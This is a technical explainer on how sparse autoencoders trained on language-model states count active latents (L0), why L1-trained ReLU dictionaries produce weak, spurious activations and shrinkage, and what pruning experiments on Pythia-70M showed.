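# Near-zero activations and the L0 count of sparse autoencoders

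## What L0 counts in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a large language model. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions, in the hope that people can interpret each one. The autoencoder may have tens of thousands or millions of directions, but it should use only a few dozen to describe any one state. L0 is the number of directions it uses for a state. Researchers compare autoencoder designs largely by how well they reproduce the model's states at a given L0.

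### From state vector to reconstruction

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, it holds a vector x of n numbers for each token. Papers usually call x the model's activation vector, but "state vector" avoids confusion with the activations of the autoencoder's own units. Researchers can take state vectors from several places in a layer. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders at three kinds of site in Google's Gemma 2 9B: the residual stream, which is a running total that each layer's attention and MLP blocks add to, and the outputs of those two blocks.

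The individual numbers in x are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the n-dimensional space and using only a few directions at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of the token "Canada", whose state vector might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover such directions without anyone listing them in advance.

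It has two parts. The encoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The matrix W_enc and the vector b_enc turn the n numbers of x into M numbers, one for each hidden unit, or latent. M is usually much larger than n. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used up to 16 million latents for the state vectors of GPT-4. Each latent's number is its pre-activation, which the function σ converts into its activation, f_i. In the original design σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Two later choices are TopK, which keeps only the K largest pre-activations on each token, and JumpReLU, which sets to zero everything below a threshold fitted during training.

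The decoder adds the pieces back together. Each latent i owns one column of W_dec, its direction d_i, so the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\,d_i.$$

A latent with an activation of zero adds nothing to the reconstruction. Any other latent adds a vector, and its length, f_i‖d_i‖, is the latent's contribution. Researchers call the set of directions d_i a dictionary, and often use that word for the whole trained autoencoder. Some papers subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which is equivalent to using the form above with a different b_enc.

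### Raw L0, and why training used L1 instead

Raw L0 is the mean, over tokens, of the number of latents with an activation above zero:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x) > 0\}\Big].$$

The symbol **1**{·} equals one when the condition inside it holds and zero otherwise. If three tokens activate 40, 50 and 60 latents, L0 over those tokens is 50. The definition has changed little over the years. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define L0 as the average number of active features on an input. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as the average number of non-zero entries per token, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, counts a latent as firing whenever its activation exceeds zero. "Non-zero" and "above zero" are equivalent here because the ReLU and its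 successors never output a negative number.

Ideally, training would minimise the autoencoder's reconstruction error plus a penalty for every active latent. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot do this directly. It uses the rate at which the objective changes as each weight changes, and a small change in a weight almost never changes the count. For example, raising an activation from 2 to 2.1 leaves the number of active latents the same, so the slope is zero. At the point where an activation leaves zero, the count jumps by one and the slope does not exist. Hurley and Rickard (2008) describe this as a general defect of the non-zero count in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, a study of fifteen measures from signal processing. They say that the count's derivative contains no information and that exhaustive search is the only way to find the sparsest solution.

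The established way round this is to charge for the sum of the activations, their L1 norm, in place of their number. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, describe L1 as a continuous relaxation of L0. The training objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i,$$

where λ sets the price of activity. Every positive activation now has the same slope, λ, which pushes it steadily towards zero, and a higher λ gives a sparser dictionary.

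L1, however, penalises an activation of 10 ten thousand times as much as one of 0.001, while L0 counts them equally. Gao and colleagues call L1 an imperfect approximation for this sort of reason, and note that it biases all positive activations towards zero, an effect called shrinkage. The L1 penalty also depends on units. Dividing the encoder's outputs by ten and multiplying the decoder's directions by ten leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged but cuts the L1 penalty to a tenth. Trainers therefore either hold every d_i at length one or penalise the sum of the contributions f_i‖d_i‖, which this rescaling doesn't change. Neither remedy removes the weak activations, because a ReLU cannot zero out a small positive pre-activation without also lowering the large ones.

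### Error, explained variance and downstream loss

A dictionary with every latent at zero has an L0 of zero but describes nothing, so L0 always comes with a measure of fidelity, which is how much of the original state the reconstruction preserves.

The simplest measure is the reconstruction error, the mean squared distance between x and x̂. It depends on the length of the state vectors, so researchers commonly divide it by the error from always guessing the average state vector. *Mind the Tail* (2026) still uses this normalised error, also called the "fraction of variance unexplained". Zero means a perfect reconstruction, and one means no improvement on guessing the average.

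Explained variance turns the scale round, so that higher is better:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)},$$

with j running over the n dimensions of the state vector and each variance taken over tokens. This is close to one minus the normalised error, though not always identical to it. A variance ignores any constant offset, so a dictionary that misses every state by the same fixed vector would lose nothing on this formula, and would lose something on the normalised error.

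Neither number says whether the part that went missing mattered to the language model. To find out, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace x with x̂ at the chosen layer, let the remaining layers carry on from there, and measure how well the model still predicts the next token. The resulting prediction loss is the downstream loss. *Jumping Ahead* reports it as an increase over the loss of the untouched model, measured on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. Others report "loss recovered", which Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in the Gated paper, write as

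$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}.$$

Here CE is the model's average cross-entropy loss when the vector in brackets is used as the activation at the chosen layer. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and a reconstruction that is always the zero vector scores 0%.

The percentage of loss recovered makes reconstructions look better than they are, because it compares them with wiping out the residual stream, which damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues report that their largest autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

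### Drawing and reading the sparsity–fidelity curve

Reconstruction error falls as L0 rises, because the decoder can use more latents on each token. A single dictionary is therefore weak evidence about its architecture (its activation function and training objective), since its error might be low only because its L0 is high.

The standard remedy is to train several dictionaries with the same architecture, number of latents and source of state vectors, but different values of λ, or of K for TopK dictionaries. Each dictionary gives one point on a plot of reconstruction error or downstream loss against L0, and the line through these points is the sparsity–fidelity curve. To compare architectures, researchers train each on the same states and call one better when its curve has less error at the same L0.

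The curves also show how many active latents each architecture needs to reach a given error. In the Gated paper, gated dictionaries needed about half as many as ReLU dictionaries for comparable fidelity. To make the comparison fair, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU dictionaries 50% more latents, because the gated ones took up to 1.5 times as much compute to train. Gao and colleagues wanted to compare architectures at an L0 of exactly 128. Only TopK can be set to that value directly, so they estimated the other architectures' errors by interpolating between the dictionaries they had.

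The differences between architectures can also depend on the L0 range. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 dictionaries for *SAEBench*, with L0 values from 20 to 1,000. On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the architectures' results differed clearly below an L0 of 100, with BatchTopK first and ReLU last. BatchTopK is a relative of TopK that picks the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. Between 100 and 500, most of the gaps closed, although ReLU still trailed.

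A better curve of reconstruction error against L0 does not guarantee a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary with infinitely many latents could reconstruct every state perfectly with one active latent per token, by keeping a separate direction for every possible state, but it would explain nothing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a more realistic failure in a toy model with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. When they forced the dictionaries to an L0 of 5, a trained dictionary that mixed several features into each latent had a squared error of 2.73, so it would have looked better on the curve than a dictionary built by hand from the true features, which had an error of 4.88. Karvonen and colleagues regard the curve as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging a dictionary, which seems about right.

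These objections all concern what the curve leaves out. A narrower worry, about its horizontal axis, would remain even if the curve were a perfect test.

### One count for 0.001 and for 10

Raw L0 counts every nonzero activation as one, whether it is 0.001 or 10. If both latents have directions of length one, deleting the weak one moves the reconstruction by a distance of 0.001, and deleting the strong one moves it by 10. Suppose two hypothetical dictionaries activate the same 50 latents at the same strengths, but one also activates 30 more at 0.001. Their reconstructions would be almost identical, but their L0 values would be 50 and 80, so the second would sit well to the right of the first on a sparsity–fidelity plot, at nearly the same height. How often real dictionaries differ in this way has to be measured.

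Criticism of the non-zero count predates sparse autoencoders. Hurley and Rickard called it unsuited to most practical settings because it gives an infinitesimal value the same weight as a large one. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) describes the count as a "highly unstable function" of the data, and He, Wang and colleagues write in *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (2026) that long tails of negligible coefficients inflate it. These three works deal with signals and images. Deng and colleagues studied a case closer to sparse autoencoders. They used an L1 penalty to fit sparse sums of directions to synthetic vectors with a known number of active features, and found that the non-zero count overestimated that number.

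Signal processing researchers have developed several "soft" counts in response. The 2012 paper uses numerical sparsity, the square of the L1 norm divided by the sum of squares. He et al. raise 2 to the power of the Shannon entropy (in bits) of the coefficients' relative sizes. Both measures give k when k coefficients are equal and the rest are zero, but otherwise the result is usually not a whole number. Two simpler alternatives are closer to L0 because each gives a whole number of latents for every token.

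The tolerance count replaces zero with a small positive number ε:

$$\text{tolerance count} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x) > \varepsilon\}\Big].$$

Thresholded L0 counts only the activations larger than ε, so it equals raw L0 when ε is zero. Hurley and Rickard list a version of it among their fifteen sparsity measures, and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to sparse autoencoders.

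The share count asks how few latents account for nearly all of the reconstruction. Write c_i = f_i‖d_i‖ for the contribution of latent i, sort the contributions on a token from largest to smallest as c_(1), c_(2) and so on, and choose a share p, such as 99%. Then

$$\text{share count} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min\Big\{k : \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{(j)}^2 \;\ge\; p\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i^2\Big\}\Big].$$

The sum on the right equals the squared norm of the reconstruction, excluding the constant b_dec, if the directions of the active latents are orthogonal. Otherwise, it is an approximation.

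Suppose that five latents are active on one token, with directions of length one at right angles:

| Latent | Activation | Squared contribution | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 83.3% |
| B | 4 | 16 | 96.7% |
| C | 2 | 4 | 99.998% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.0025 | just under 100% |
| E | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 100% |

Raw L0 on this token is 5. The tolerance count is 4 if ε is 0.01 and 3 if ε is 0.1. The share count is 3 at a share of 99% and 2 at 95%. The two soft counts are about 2.1 for numerical sparsity and 2.5 for the entropy measure.

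## Why ReLU dictionaries trained with L1 fire weakly

Latents D and E in that example count towards raw L0 but add almost nothing to the reconstruction. Dictionaries with a ReLU and an L1 penalty produce such activations because the ReLU lets small positive values through and removing them would barely reduce the penalty. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, so weak activations and shrinkage tend to appear together.

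### A toy model of one latent

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model of a single latent. Its pre-activation is high on tokens where its feature is present and low, but not always negative, on tokens where the feature is absent.

Suppose a latent's pre-activation is close to 6 when its feature is present and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 when it is absent. The ReLU keeps the positive half of that range, so the latent is active on about half of the tokens that lack its feature. These spurious activations are much smaller than 6, but if the feature is present on one token in a thousand, there are about 500 of them for every true one.

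Training can remove spurious activations by lowering the latent's entry in the encoder bias, b_enc. If the pre-activation is between −1 and 1 when the feature is absent, lowering the bias by 1 shifts that range to between −2 and 0, and the ReLU outputs zero. But the bias applies to every token, so a true pre-activation of 6 becomes 5, and the reconstruction is too small in that direction. A smaller shift would leave some spurious activations and still underestimate the true ones.

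A JumpReLU avoids this trade-off because its threshold is separate from the bias. With a threshold of 1 and the original bias, it zeroes every value up to 1 and leaves 6 unchanged.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues make the same point about the encoder as a whole in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the Gated paper. The encoder's output is used both to detect which features are present and to estimate how strong they are. A sparsity penalty is necessary for detection, but it biases the estimates of strength.

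### Soft and hard thresholding

The toy model leaves open how far training will lower the bias. For a dictionary with only one latent, a short calculation gives the answer. Let the latent's direction have length one, and let z be the component of the state vector along it. An activation of f leaves a squared error of (z − f)² in this direction and does not affect the error in any other. The part of the L1 objective that depends on f is therefore

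$$(z - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad f \ge 0.$$

Its slope is −2(z − f) + λ, which is zero at f = z − λ/2. If that value is negative, the best permitted activation is zero. The solution is

$$f^* = \max\!\left(0,\; z - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right),$$

which is a ReLU with a bias of −λ/2. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. It subtracts the same amount from every activation that survives, so a weak feature loses a larger share of its strength than a strong one.

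The rule is continuous at z = λ/2, where the latent switches on, so when z is just above λ/2, the best activation is just above zero. The objective is z² with f at zero and λz − λ²/4 at the best f. The difference is (z − λ/2)², which equals f². An activation of 0.01 therefore lowers the objective by only 0.0001 but adds 1 to the token's L0.

The same formula gives the frequency of weak activations. An activation lies between 0 and a small number ε exactly when z lies between λ/2 and λ/2 + ε. If p is the probability density of z over tokens, the share of tokens where this happens is

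$$P(0 < f^* < \varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon \, p(\lambda/2).$$

Unless the density is zero at λ/2, arbitrarily small activations occur. The number below ε falls in proportion to ε, so the distribution has no gap separating "practically zero" from "small".

An L0 penalty leads to a different rule. The objective is now

$$(z - f)^2 + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{f > 0\}.$$

Any positive activation adds λ to the loss, whatever its size, so the best activation for an active latent is z, which leaves no error. An inactive latent leaves an error of z², so the latent should be active when z exceeds √λ. This is hard thresholding, which a JumpReLU with its threshold at √λ implements exactly, so no activation between 0 and √λ ever occurs.

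The table shows both rules with the switching point set to 1, which requires λ = 2 for the L1 penalty and λ = 1 for the L0 penalty.

| z | Activation under L1 | Activation under L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 |

*AbsTopK* (2025) derives both rules from the proximal operator, a function that takes a number and returns the best compromise between staying close to it and keeping a penalty low. The L1 penalty, restricted to non-negative values, gives a shifted ReLU, and the L0 penalty gives a JumpReLU. The paper halves the squared error, so its shift is λ and its threshold is √(2λ), but the rules are otherwise the same. A limit of k active latents gives TopK, which behaves like a hard threshold whose height changes from token to token, so the latents above it keep their full values. According to *Understanding AI from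 the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, this is why TopK avoids the shrinkage of L1 training.

*Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the soft-thresholding result in slightly different notation. For a feature of strength g, the autoencoder learns an activation of g − cd/2, where d is the number of dimensions and c is the weight of the penalty. The product cd replaces λ, which would follow if the squared error is averaged over the d dimensions instead of summed. A feature weaker than cd/2 disappears from the dictionary's output. An L1 penalty can therefore remove a weak true feature on one token and let slightly stronger noise through on the next.

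### A worked example with Gaussian noise

Even if each latent rarely activates spuriously, these activations add up across the thousands of latents in a dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents, and that whenever a latent's feature is absent, its pre-activation is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independently of every other latent. Real dictionaries depart from this idealisation in several ways, but it allows exact arithmetic.

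With a bias of −3σ, a spurious activation requires noise above 3σ, which has a probability of about 0.00135. Across 16,384 latents, that gives about 22 spurious activations per token. The table shows the same calculation for other settings, along with the activation that results from a true pre-activation of 10σ.

| Setting | Spurious activations per token | Their mean size | A true 10σ becomes |
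|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 8,192 | 0.80σ | 10σ |
| ReLU, bias of −2σ | 373 | 0.37σ | 8σ |
| ReLU, bias of −3σ | 22 | 0.28σ | 7σ |
| ReLU, bias of −4σ | 0.5 | 0.23σ | 6σ |
| No bias, threshold at 4σ | 0.5 | 4.23σ | 10σ |

The ReLU matches the threshold's count of 0.5 only if it shrinks the true activation by 40%. By the rule in the previous part, a bias of −4σ corresponds to λ = 8σ. Reducing this shrinkage requires a lower λ, which raises L0.

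The effect on raw L0 is large. Suppose 40 features are present on a token, each with a pre-activation of 10σ. With a bias of −3σ, raw L0 is about 62, so more than a third of the count is spurious. If all directions have length one, the spurious activations supply only about 0.2% of the sum of squared contributions. The two alternative counts are close to the true value of 40, at about 40.5 for a tolerance count with ε = σ and 40 for a share count at 99%. With a bias of −2σ, raw L0 would be about 413.

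In the example, at a bias of −3σ, about six of the 22 spurious activations are below 0.1σ, and fewer than one is below 0.01σ. The mean of all 22 is 0.28σ, about one twenty-fifth of the true value of 7σ. Activations ten thousand times smaller than the strong ones, like latent E's, would be rare. If noise of this kind is the main source of weak activations, most of them are much smaller than the strong ones but not close to zero in absolute terms, and a very small tolerance would miss them.

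A feature that is present can also have a small activation. A true feature with a pre-activation of 3.5σ would appear at 0.5σ under the −3σ bias, and about four spurious activations on the same token would be larger. A cut-off that removed those would remove the true one too, as would the threshold at 4σ. The 0.5 spurious activations that pass that threshold are a different sort of error. They are larger than 4σ, over 40% of the size of a true activation, so a tolerance count with ε = σ would include them. A share count at 99% would usually leave them out on a token with 40 true activations of 10σ, because each adds only about 0.4% to the sum of squared contributions.

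### What the idealisation omits

The example treats the noise on different latents as independent, which cannot be right for a real dictionary. A model with 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually orthogonal directions, so a dictionary with thousands of latents must contain directions that overlap. A strong feature raises the pre-activations of latents whose encoder directions partly align with it. If a feature of strength 10σ has a cosine of 0.2 with another latent's encoder direction, it adds 2σ to that latent's pre-activation, and the chance of passing a bias of −3σ rises from 0.00135 to 0.16. Spurious activations would then cluster on tokens where a related feature is strong, and their sizes would depend on that feature's strength.

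Overlap between latent directions also changes the amount of shrinkage. If two active latents have unit-length directions with cosine c, minimising the full L1 objective reduces each activation by λ/(2(1 + c)) instead of λ/2. The reduction is λ/3 at a cosine of 0.5 and λ at −0.5. The one-latent rule, which subtracts a constant λ/2, is exact only when the active directions are orthogonal.

Co-occurring features also produce weak activations that are not spurious. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* studies synthetic data with controlled feature co-occurrence. In absorption, the latent for a general feature does not fire on tokens where a more specific feature is also present, because the specific feature's latent has taken over part of the general one's direction. When the relative strengths of the co-occurring features vary, the general latent sometimes fires weakly. The general feature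 is present on those tokens, so deleting the weak activation would remove a real but partial signal. The Gaussian example does not include this case, and would classify every weak activation as noise or as a weak feature.

The example holds the encoder weights fixed, though training can rescale them. If the encoder multiplied its output by 10/7 after the −3σ bias, a pre-activation of 10σ would again give an activation of 10σ, but the correction would be exact only at that strength. A pre-activation of 8σ would give 7.1σ, and one of 12σ would give 12.9σ. The 22 spurious activations would remain, and their mean size would grow from 0.28σ to 0.40σ. The L1 penalty also discourages this rescaling because it increases with activation size.

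These omissions have different effects. Overlap between directions would probably raise the number of spurious activations at a given bias, absorption adds weak activations of another kind, and rescaling changes the activations' sizes but not their count. The figure of 22 per token is therefore not an estimate for any real dictionary.

### Shrinkage in trained dictionaries

Experiments on language models confirm that L1 dictionaries underestimate their activations, though the size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. Comparing the length of the reconstruction with the length of the original state vector exaggerates shrinkage, because even an unbiased reconstruction is too short if the dictionary fails to capture part of the original.

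In the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore ask which single factor would best correct the reconstructions. They define the relative reconstruction bias γ as the number for which x̂/γ has the lowest mean squared error, and show that

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}.$$

A γ of 1 means that no overall rescaling would help, and a γ below 1 indicates shrinkage. On the MLP activations of a one-layer language model, the ReLU dictionaries had a γ below 1, and it fell further as λ rose and L0 dropped. The one-latent rule predicts a change in this direction because it subtracts λ/2. Gated dictionaries apply the L1 penalty only to the part of the encoder that detects features, and their γ stayed close to 1. The pattern also held on Pythia-2.8B, a larger open model.

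*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that an L1 dictionary lost up to about 25% of its magnitude at an L0 of about 22. The dictionary had 4,096 latents and was trained on the third layer of Pythia-70M, a small model with 512 dimensions. The paper's explanation is that state vectors in language models contain strongly correlated features, so a trainer has to raise the penalty a lot to suppress the unwanted ones, which also shrinks the true activations.

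The 25% probably overstates the shrinkage of individual activations. The paper's shrinkage ratio is the mean L1 norm of the reconstruction x̂ divided by the mean L1 norm of x, so incomplete reconstruction also lowers it. TopK dictionaries, which have no L1 penalty, had a ratio of 0.954 at an L0 of 128, where they explained 90.4% of the variance. As a rough rule, if the state vectors average out near zero, the relative length of an unbiased reconstruction should be about the square root of the explained variance, and the square root of 0.904 is 0.951.

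At L0 values of 16 and 32, the TopK dictionaries explained 68% and 76% of the variance, so by the rule their reconstructions would be 18% and 13% too short even without shrinkage. An L1 dictionary at an L0 of 22 probably wouldn't explain more of the variance than TopK, so more than half of the 25% could come from what the dictionary left out. The rule is approximate here, because it applies to Euclidean length and the paper uses the L1 norm, but it suggests that 25% is an upper limit on the shrinkage.

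Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether encoders underestimate their activations. They ran the encoder on a state vector, then froze the decoder and the set of active latents. Next, they searched for the non-negative activations of those latents that gave the lowest reconstruction error. If the encoder had underestimated its activations, this refinement should raise them. On average, it raised them for ReLU dictionaries. For TopK dictionaries, the adjustments were smaller and showed no upward tendency.

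Refinement reduced reconstruction error and downstream loss for both kinds of dictionary but closed only part of the gap between them. If shrinkage were the only problem with L1 training, better activations on the same latents should have brought the ReLU dictionaries level with TopK. The remaining gap must come from the choice of active latents, the decoder directions, or both. Spurious activations are one possible cause, because a spuriously active latent takes a place in L0 that a useful one could have filled, and refinement cannot replace it with another.

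The Gated paper contains a similar but more restricted test. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained ReLU dictionary and learned a scale and a shift for each latent, which changed the sizes of its activations but not the directions of its encoder or decoder. This removed the shrinkage but improved the dictionary's sparsity–fidelity curve only a little, and a significant gap to the gated dictionaries remained. They conclude that most of the gated dictionaries' advantage comes from better encoder and decoder directions.

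That conclusion is reasonable, but the test cannot separate the effect of better directions from that of a cleaner choice of active latents, because the frozen encoder still determines which latents are on. The same paper allows for the second possibility, noting that L0 is "quite sensitive to noise" and that standard dictionaries tend to have a number of latents with very low activations. It suggests that pruning those activations from a finished ReLU dictionary might close some of the gap.

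## Pythia-70M: deleting activations below a cut-off

A 2024 forum post, *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, tested whether a dictionary's weakest activations matter to a small language model or only describe noise in its internal state. The experimenters set the weakest activations of trained dictionaries to zero and measured the change in reconstruction error and downstream loss.

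The experimenters used Pythia-70M-deduped, a version of Pythia-70M trained on text with duplicates removed. They trained L1-penalized dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 3, using 400 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They describe the dictionary as having four times as many latents as "datapoints", which probably means four times the residual stream's 512 dimensions, or 2,048 latents. They used neither of two common techniques for reviving latents that stop firing during training.

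### Four rules for deletion

"Weakest" can mean weakest on a token, weakest for a latent, or weakest overall, and the experimenters tried all of these.

| Rule | What it sets to zero |
|---|---|
| Lowest k | The k weakest activations on each token |
| Share of maximum | Activations below a percentage, such as 10%, of that latent's highest activation |
| Quantile | The weakest 10%, say, of each latent's activations |
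| Global cut-off | Every activation below one number, such as 0.1, for all latents |

The share-of-maximum and quantile rules give each latent its own cut-off because some latents have activations about ten times larger on average than others, so a value of 0.5 might be weak for one latent and strong for another. The global cut-off ignores this difference, yet gave the best trade-off between L0 and downstream loss.

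A likely explanation is that an activation's absolute size determines how far its deletion moves the reconstruction, because the experimenters held the decoder directions at a fixed length. Suppose latent A has a maximum activation of 20 and latent B has a maximum of 0.5. On a token where A fires at 1.5 and B at 0.06, a 10% share-of-maximum rule deletes A and keeps B, although A contributes 25 times as much. A global cut-off of 0.1 keeps A and deletes B. The lowest-k rule has a different weakness, since it removes the same number of activations from a token with 10 active latents as from a token with 60.

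The ranking of the four rules is less certain than the other results. The experimenters ran that comparison on a different dictionary, and its chart is the only one they did not redo after a reader asked why the cross-entropy loss was above 5.0 everywhere. They explained that most of their text samples began in the middle of a document, where Pythia-70M-deduped predicts unusually badly, and that they had trained the dictionaries on the Pile but evaluated them on another collection. Evaluating on the Pile lowered the loss and left the results similar, except at low L0.

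Another reader corrected the claim that a global cut-off is equivalent to changing the encoder bias. Lowering the bias acts as a soft threshold, so it would shrink the strong activations further, while a cut-off is a hard threshold and would leave them unchanged.

### Whether the joint rise rules out noise

The global cut-off could halve L0 while raising cross-entropy by about 0.08. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit, that raises the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between) by about 8%. The reconstruction error also rose.

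Deleting the weak activations raised both the reconstruction error and the downstream loss, so the experimenters concluded that these activations matter for both. They had hoped that only the reconstruction error would rise. That would happen if the dictionary used its weak activations to reproduce noise in the state vector x, meaning variation that the rest of the language model ignores.

Only the rise in downstream loss supports that conclusion. Reconstruction error should rise under either hypothesis, because an L1 dictionary already reconstructs too little along each active direction, and deleting a latent's activation leaves more of the state vector unexplained. Even a spurious activation can reduce the error if other features give the state vector a component along that latent's direction.

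The rise in downstream loss rules out the strict version of the noise hypothesis, that none of the deleted activations were useful. It does not show that most of them were useful, since a mixture of 80% noise and 20% signal would also raise the loss. Estimating the proportions would have required a comparison, such as the loss from a random error of the same length, or from deleting a few strong activations with the same total effect on the reconstruction.

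The cut-off also deleted activations well above zero. Halving L0 means deleting everything below the median activation, which the experimenters estimated at 0.28 for an L1 dictionary, using a few tokens. If that figure applies to the dictionary they pruned, the cut-off was nearer 0.28 than the 0.1 they gave as an example. The result therefore concerns the weaker half of all activations, and is weak evidence about those at 0.01 or 0.001.

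Shrinkage complicates the test further, because the activations that survive a cut-off are still too small. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the refinement test by Gao and colleagues, which keeps the active latents fixed and changes only their strengths. For an L1 dictionary, refitting closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the activations by nearly a quarter on average. Where directions overlap, weak latents may supply some of the length that the strong ones lost. Refitting the survivors after a deletion might undo part of the damage, so the rise of 0.08 probably overstates how much information only the weak latents carried. The forum post reports no such refitting.

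Deletion could still be worthwhile if it raises reconstruction error less than other ways of lowering L0. The usual way is to train with a higher L1 weight (λ), which also shrinks the strong activations. The experimenters applied the cut-off to dictionaries trained with different L1 weights and found the same pattern across them. They present deletion as an improvement, with lower reconstruction error at a given L0. So the weak activations helped reconstruction, but less than their share of L0 would suggest.

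### A penalty on square roots

A cut-off acts on a finished dictionary. The experimenters also tried to discourage weak activations during training, using dictionaries that Lucia Quirke had trained with a penalty on the square root of each activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sqrt{f_i}.$$

The table compares the two penalties at the same λ. The charge is the amount an activation adds to the loss, and the slope is how strongly training pushes the activation towards zero.

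| Activation | Charge under L1 | Charge under square root | Slope under L1 | Slope under square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01λ | 0.1λ | λ | 5λ |
| 0.25 | 0.25λ | 0.5λ | λ | λ |
| 1 | λ | λ | λ | 0.5λ |
| 4 | 4λ | 2λ | λ | 0.25λ |
| 25 | 25λ | 5λ | λ | 0.1λ |

The experimenters say the square root penalizes activations below 1 more than L1 does and those above 1 less. This is true of the size of the penalty, but training follows its slope, which is steeper than L1's only below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 1, the square-root penalty is larger than L1 but pushes activations toward zero less strongly.

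For a single latent with a direction of length one, the best activation f when the latent is active is now z − λ/(4√f), so the shrinkage falls as the activation grows. With λ = 2 and z = 10, the best activation is about 9.84, against 9 under L1. Unlike under L1, the best activation also jumps when the latent switches on. The losses of an active and an inactive latent are equal at z = 1.5(λ/2)^(2/3), where the activation is (λ/2)^(2/3), the smallest useful value. With λ = 2, the latent should stay off until z reaches 1.5 and then start at 1.

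A ReLU encoder cannot make that jump, because its output rises continuously from zero. The square-root penalty can therefore make weak activations rarer but cannot leave a clean gap above zero. Consistent with this, the median activation rose from 0.28 with the L1 penalty to 0.43 with the square root, and Quirke anecdotally noticed fewer small, uninterpretable activations. Some of the rise may come from reduced shrinkage, which would increase the median even if no weak activations disappeared.

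The square-root dictionaries had a lower L0 for the same downstream loss over most of the range. The length of their reconstructions relative to the original state vectors improved most, as expected from a penalty that is lighter on strong activations, but direction and mean squared error improved too. At an L0 of about 15, however, the plain L1 dictionaries did better.

The post does not explain the reversal. One possibility is that the penalty silences latents that would otherwise have become useful, because a very sparse dictionary needs a high λ and the square root's slope grows without limit as an activation approaches zero. With the square-root penalty, the experimenters did find more latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. That count is crude, because they calculated their statistics on about 100,000 tokens, so a latent below that threshold had probably not fired in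 the sample at all.

Taking the square root twice gave worse results than taking it once. The experimenters also suggested a penalty of √(0.1f), to concentrate the pressure on activations around 0.01. But √(0.1f) is about 0.32√f, so this is equivalent to changing λ. They also suggested exponents between 1 and 1/4, which would change the shape of the penalty.

### What latents respond to when they fire weakly

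An activation can be useful to the language model without making sense to a person. The experimenters had started from the problem of activations that people couldn't interpret. One latent in their dictionary fired mostly on apostrophes, but its weaker activations included some related tokens, then many unrelated ones. They saw a similar pattern among the latents active on a single token. If 20 were active, the top five or so made a decent amount of sense, and the rest made less and less. This was an informal impression, but researchers at the AI company Anthropic have measured the same decline.

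In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an L1 dictionary of 4,096 latents on a one-layer language model and studied one latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Its share was 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% when the activation was above 5. If the latent stands for Arabic script, three in four of its weakest activations were therefore spurious. The weakest activations still carried information, because Arabic text was about 190 times more common among those tokens than in the training data as a whole.

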